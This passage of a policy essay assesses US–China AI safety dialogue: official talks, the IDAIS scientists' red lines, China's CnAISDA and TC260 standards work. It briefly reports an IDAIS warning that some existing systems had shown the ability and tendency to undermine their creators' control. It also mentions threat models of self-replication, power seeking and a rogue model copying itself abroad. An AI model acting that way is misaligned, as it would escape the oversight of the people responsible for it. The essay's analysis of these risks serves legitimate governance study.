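The new dialogue has met at least once, in New York in September, as part of trade negotiations. It is unclear whether a second session took place. On 24 November, after the Shenzhen meeting, a commentary on the Chinese news site Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next"), still described the next round as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced one by early December. They may count the presidents' conversation as the November exchange, in which case the technical experts have not yet held theirs.

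Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, but Xi still met Trump. McGuire can fairly treat this as some evidence that export controls won't drive Beijing away from talks. The meeting doesn't support his stronger claim that pressure will change Beijing's calculations on safety, because Beijing hasn't yet accepted anything that would constrain its developers.

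### Slowing down

In 2024, Zhou, Ng and Tse asked in The Diplomat whether developers could agree on circumstances in which they would slow down or pause. The dialogue has not addressed this question. Neither the September texts nor Yuyuan Tantian's list for November mentions it.

Beijing understandably resists slowing frontier development, since a country that is behind has little reason to help freeze the gap. Many Chinese commentators suspect that American talk of safety is meant to keep China behind. Kimmel cites an op-ed in Chinese state media which claimed that the United States had conflated AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Cai Cuihong, the Fudan University scholar who favours exchanges on testing, also warned in May that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. In July, Xi similarly objected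 to "overstretching" national security.

Washington has been an obstacle too. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent argued after Shenzhen that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead. Neither government has offered the other a slowdown, so it's hard to say how much difference China's opposition has made.

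### Two of Zhou's proposals

The first of the four proposals in The Diplomat was for joint measures against frontier risks. *The State of AI Safety in China* puts it in a form that can be tested, calling for "concrete progress on international AI safety standards and evaluations". By that test, official US–China diplomacy has achieved very little. After two and a half years, the two governments have no common standard for frontier models and have announced no joint evaluation of one. The incident channel comes closest, and would count as a joint measure if the two governments staffed it and agreed on what to report.

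This is consistent with Zhou, Ng and Tse's view that China is willing to take part. China signed texts that others proposed, and the United States was at least as responsible for the long gap. Their argument was weaker in moving from agreement that a danger exists to agreement on what to do about it. Governments took only two days at Bletchley to agree that the danger exists. China and the United States have so far made the most progress on what to do about it in the case of nuclear weapons, where each had its own reasons to want a human in charge.

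Their proposal to share AI's benefits with developing countries has advanced much more easily. Besides the July resolution and the initiatives that followed it, China has courted African and Arab countries and the BRICS group of emerging economies. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi and a vice-minister of foreign affairs repeated the proposal that autumn, although Concordia AI noted in its newsletter that there were still few details. Wong and Fedasiuk would see all of this as a way to spread Chinese products and rules.

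Most of this activity consists of announcements, which give little information about how many people China has trained or which languages its models now handle better. It has also had little to do with safety. In April 2024, China's internet regulator published a statement on AI cooperation with Africa that focused on research, infrastructure and technology transfer, and only briefly mentioned preventing misuse and cyberattacks. Chinese training programmes would better serve the safety purpose that Zhou, Ng and Tse had in mind if they taught officials in developing countries to test models as well as use them.

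## What scientists' dialogues and China's safety association show

Experts from China and the West kept meeting while the two governments were not talking. A participant in some of these meetings wrote in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that think tanks, experts and companies had stayed in fairly active contact, although the two sides understood "AI safety" very differently. Zhou's claim that China has people worth working with rests largely on such contacts, so it matters what they have produced and whether officials in Beijing listen to the experts involved.

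### Counting the dialogues

In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse counted eight unofficial dialogues (Track 1.5 and Track 2) on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Only two were mainly about frontier safety. They put the number of unofficial dialogues of all kinds between China and the United States alone at 40 or more.

Most participants were experts in foreign policy or military affairs. Few were academic scientists, company representatives, or specialists in biosecurity or cybersecurity. This is a weakness because a retired diplomat may know what makes an agreement last but probably can't judge whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge works.

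The count comes from Concordia AI's own database, and the slides don't give the criteria for including a dialogue or say how much of its agenda had to concern frontier risks. The numbers are so small that reclassifying one dialogue would raise the frontier share from a quarter to more than a third, but it would still be true that few of these meetings dealt with the most serious risks.

Kimmel reported in 2026 that Concordia AI now counts 12 "Track IIs" between China and the West. That is half as many again as the earlier count, but the two may not be comparable. Kimmel doesn't give the period or the method, and the new count may leave out the Track 1.5 talks that the old one included. The count also doesn't show how many of the 12 are about frontier safety. The evidence that the biosecurity gap has narrowed is better. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, launched a forum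 on AI and biology in April 2024, and another organiser, INHR, added biology to its AI dialogues. Concordia AI described these as the first China–Western discussions of how AI and biology combine.

Kimmel also asked seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people from the unofficial dialogues and AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel found most of these people through personal contacts, so the poll is only suggestive. Still, the former officials' lower expectations are a reason not to treat a friendly Track 2 meeting as a preview of what governments will do.

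### What the scientists agreed

One of the two frontier dialogues in the 2024 count was the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convene it. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Yao is the only winner in China. IDAIS first met in Britain in October 2023.

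At the second IDAIS meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI must not cross: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, assisting weapon development, cyberattacks, and deception. According to their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, no system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", and none should "unduly" increase its own power. These are useful starting points but leave a lot open. A company that approved every step while its model built a more powerful successor would not cross the first line, and somebody would have to decide which increases in power are undue.

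The Venice meeting in September 2024 was about how to enforce the red lines. Participants proposed that national safety authorities make emergency preparedness agreements, which would include registering models, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Developers would have to show their own governments that a system would not cross the red lines. An international body could later check how governments enforce this, and countries could deny market access to anyone who failed to comply, as IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* sets out. Participants also wanted global funding for safety research.

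A fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025. The signatories of its statement, who included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, again asked for safety assurances from developers and for red lines that others could verify. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), they also warned that some existing systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. Earlier statements had placed such risks mostly in the future. Tse signed this statement, so Concordia AI is no longer a detached observer of IDAIS. There appears to have been no fifth meeting so far.

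Zhou, Ng and Tse gave IDAIS its own slide and described its joint declarations as "substantive". They didn't formally rank it above other dialogues, but it stood out because its participants named particular behaviours to forbid and proposed that developers register models above a certain capability. Its Chinese signatories were also well placed, including Fu Ying, the former vice-minister of foreign affairs, Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, and leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory.

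None of them could commit an institution. Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, signed in a personal capacity, so ByteDance promised nothing. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed too, but his company still disclosed no tests for frontier risks. Almost everything in the Venice statement needs government action, which the scientists can only request. In Beijing, they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This is the scientists' account, and officials can be enthusiastic about a statement without acting on it.

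### China's answer to the AI safety institutes

In late 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an *AI safety institute*, a national body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Concordia AI's review of 2024 noted that China had no national equivalent, although the Beijing and Shanghai city governments had set up similar bodies. Several groups seemed to want the national role, and some put up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute, according to the Carnegie Endowment study *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

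A coalition of Chinese institutions more or less settled the question in February 2025 by launching the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue Lan presented it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. The summit was a mixed success for anyone hoping for Chinese engagement on safety. China sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, who was much more senior than its representative at Bletchley, though it was asked to do less on safety in Paris. It also signed the final statement, which the United States and Britain did not. But that statement mostly promoted AI development, and governments agreed on no concrete safety measures, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

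The newsletter, which doesn't carry Zhou's name, lists eight founding members:

- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Peking University and Tsinghua University;
- three state-backed laboratories, namely BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- two think tanks linked to the industry ministry, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

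CCID is an unusual member because it had played little part in international AI policy and normally supports industry, including military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support, or to argue for development among members who care more about safety.

CnAISDA's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". It puts development before safety, the reverse of the English name. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development as the main priority at home. "Network" (网络) is also more accurate than "association", because CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies.

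The British and American institutes are government organisations that test companies' models themselves. The British one started with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. In October 2025, CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget of its own or Chinese-language website, according to a follow-up by the same three authors in AI Frontiers. Some members, such as Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, do test models, but they would do so without CnAISDA. Its structure is closer to that of the Canadian and French institutes, which are also networks. But CnAISDA's founders, unlike those of the French institute, explicitly discussed catastrophic risk. In the document they presented in Paris, they called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks.

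CnAISDA's first big event after the launch was a plenary session on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. There, Huo Fupeng, an official from the state planning agency, confirmed that the government supported CnAISDA. Until then, only CnAISDA's own leaders had said so. The session also produced a new version of the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had made in December 2024. The companies now promised to take part in international exchanges and to assess the risks of misuse more closely, but the new text dropped the references to research on AI agents and didn't define "frontier" risks. Concordia AI counted five additional signatories, but AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek, one of the original 17, was missing from the second round.

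In 2026 CnAISDA was still not a Chinese equivalent of the British institute. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* treats it as one of many organizations involved and finds that Beijing has not clearly given any body the power to evaluate frontier risks. This complicates the US–China dialogue, because American officials who want to compare testing methods would have no single Chinese agency to contact. CnAISDA may matter more for the people it brought together, several of whom already had influence in other posts.

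### Do these experts influence Beijing?

Singer and colleagues think they may, mainly because of the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025. The official summary called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and CnAISDA's founders had asked for something similar two months earlier. But the Communist Party had already called for AI safety oversight in July 2024, before CnAISDA existed, so its leaders may have got the idea elsewhere.

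The expert who briefed the Politburo that day was Zheng Nanning, a former university president who is not among CnAISDA's listed leaders. In July he warned publicly that AI that controls its own training could escape human prediction and control. Concordia AI noted that he had not spoken publicly about such risks before. If he told the Politburo the same thing, China's leaders heard the warning from someone outside the usual circle. That would make CnAISDA's influence look smaller, but it may also mean that the circle's ideas had spread to scientists the leadership trusts.

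IDAIS shows up more clearly in the work of China's technical experts. In September 2024 the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published a framework on AI safety, and a journal under a government cybersecurity body ran several expert commentaries on it. One, by researchers at the state-backed Zhongguancun Lab, quoted the warnings from the Venice meeting. So people who interpret China's standards were reading what the scientists had agreed and considered it respectable enough to cite.

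This channel became more direct in 2026, when TC260 set up a working group on AI safety. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs it, and Wei Kai of CAICT is one of its vice-chairs. Both are leaders of CnAISDA. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report on the risks of AI agents that the committee has since published. The working group is the strongest evidence of influence so far. Chinese regulators rely on TC260's documents when they assess generative AI products, so a requirement that the group writes could change what developers have to do. But police and cybersecurity bodies hold the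 other vice-chairs, and frontier risks will have to compete with the committee's other priorities for 2026, which include personal data and chatbots that imitate people.

Other evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese regulators were still concerned mainly with controlling content. That may be starting to change, since Concordia AI reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology. The experts don't all agree on how much loss of control matters. AI Safety in China reported that CAICT, a think tank and founding member of CnAISDA, gave it a medium-to-low priority in late 2025.

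Xi has also turned his attention to another organization. In July 2026 he spoke at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai, has 29 founding members and focuses on AI infrastructure for developing countries. CnAISDA has never had that kind of political support. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a voice in international discussions.

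The experts have also failed to make Beijing open to slowing down. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Trump also opposed it, so the reaction wasn't unique to China. Confidence in the state's power may partly explain Beijing's position. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. Officials who think that would work have less reason to worry about losing control, but these measures would do little against a model that had already copied itself to computers abroad.

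The US government has made the experts' work harder. In March 2025 it put BAAI on the Entity List, which restricts American trade and technology transfers with listed organisations. The listing doesn't forbid conversation, but AI Frontiers expects it to discourage American researchers, who may not know where the legal limits are. In June the government renamed its own safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and US officials were sceptical of technical cooperation with China. The main job of China's safety association is to talk to foreign institutes, so it will be much less useful if the American institute, the most important of them, won't talk to it.

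Judging by Zhou's findings as of 2024, the experts seem to have influenced which risks Chinese officials recognise and who writes the technical standards. There is much less evidence that they have changed the leadership's top priorities.

### Governance ideas and joint research

The exchange of governance ideas has probably done best of the proposals in The Diplomat. It was already under way when the Spring report came out. That April, the World Digital Technology Academy, an international body, released a standard on the security of large models, written mostly by Ant Group employees. Western and Chinese companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Baidu and Tencent, helped write or review this standard and a companion one on generative AI.

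Since then, Chinese institutions have borrowed a good deal from abroad. The 17 companies' commitments resemble those that developers from several countries made in Seoul. When CAICT asked the companies to share how they evaluate risk, it pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies on dangerous capabilities. Shanghai AI Lab used the British institute's testing software for its own evaluations. Singer and colleagues argue that ideas can spread this way, with each country adopting what suits its interests, even when no treaty or international institution requires it.

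They are probably right, but this is only partly a success for dialogue. Chinese researchers could have read the American policies without meeting anyone from OpenAI. Most of these ideas also came to China from the West, whereas Zhou, Ng and Tse had wanted countries to learn from each other. And borrowing a rule did not ensure that companies followed it. CAICT's published summaries of how companies were carrying out their commitments were too general to show what any one company did.

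Governments have exchanged ideas less openly. Britain and China started an official dialogue on AI in 2025, but only China published a summary. It gave little detail, so Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* could report only that frontier safety might have been on the agenda. Governments have plenty of subjects they could discuss. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, an Oxford study, compared over 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents to find topics on which the two countries already had significant common ground.

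Chinese and foreign scientists have done more to agree on what to study than to carry out research together. Chinese scientists advised on the International AI Safety Report. Ng helped write its 2025 edition, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists her as a contributor. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Wilfred and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common research agenda and has Chinese co-authors, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. There has been some joint technical work too, and Concordia AI's review of 2024 highlighted three papers on the dangers of AI in science as strong examples of international collaboration. That is a small number, given that Chinese institutions published about 18 frontier safety papers a month that year.

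No government or leading developer appears to have adopted the minimum one-third share of funding for safety research that Zhou, Ng and Tse proposed and the first two IDAIS meetings endorsed. CnAISDA's founding document and the action plan that the World AI Conference released in July 2025 both encouraged countries to spend more on safety research, but neither gave a figure.

The funding figures in the Spring report give an idea of how wide the gap is. One call for proposals from China's main science foundation devoted two of its six research topics, or a third, to alignment and safety testing, but the whole call was worth only about $400,000. In a larger call, worth about $2.8 million, safety was one topic out of eleven. A company can also easily evade a minimum share by relabeling ordinary work on reliability or content filtering as safety. Ant Group's figure for staff working on ethics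 already had this problem. Before anyone could enforce a minimum, the two countries would have to agree on which research counts as safety.
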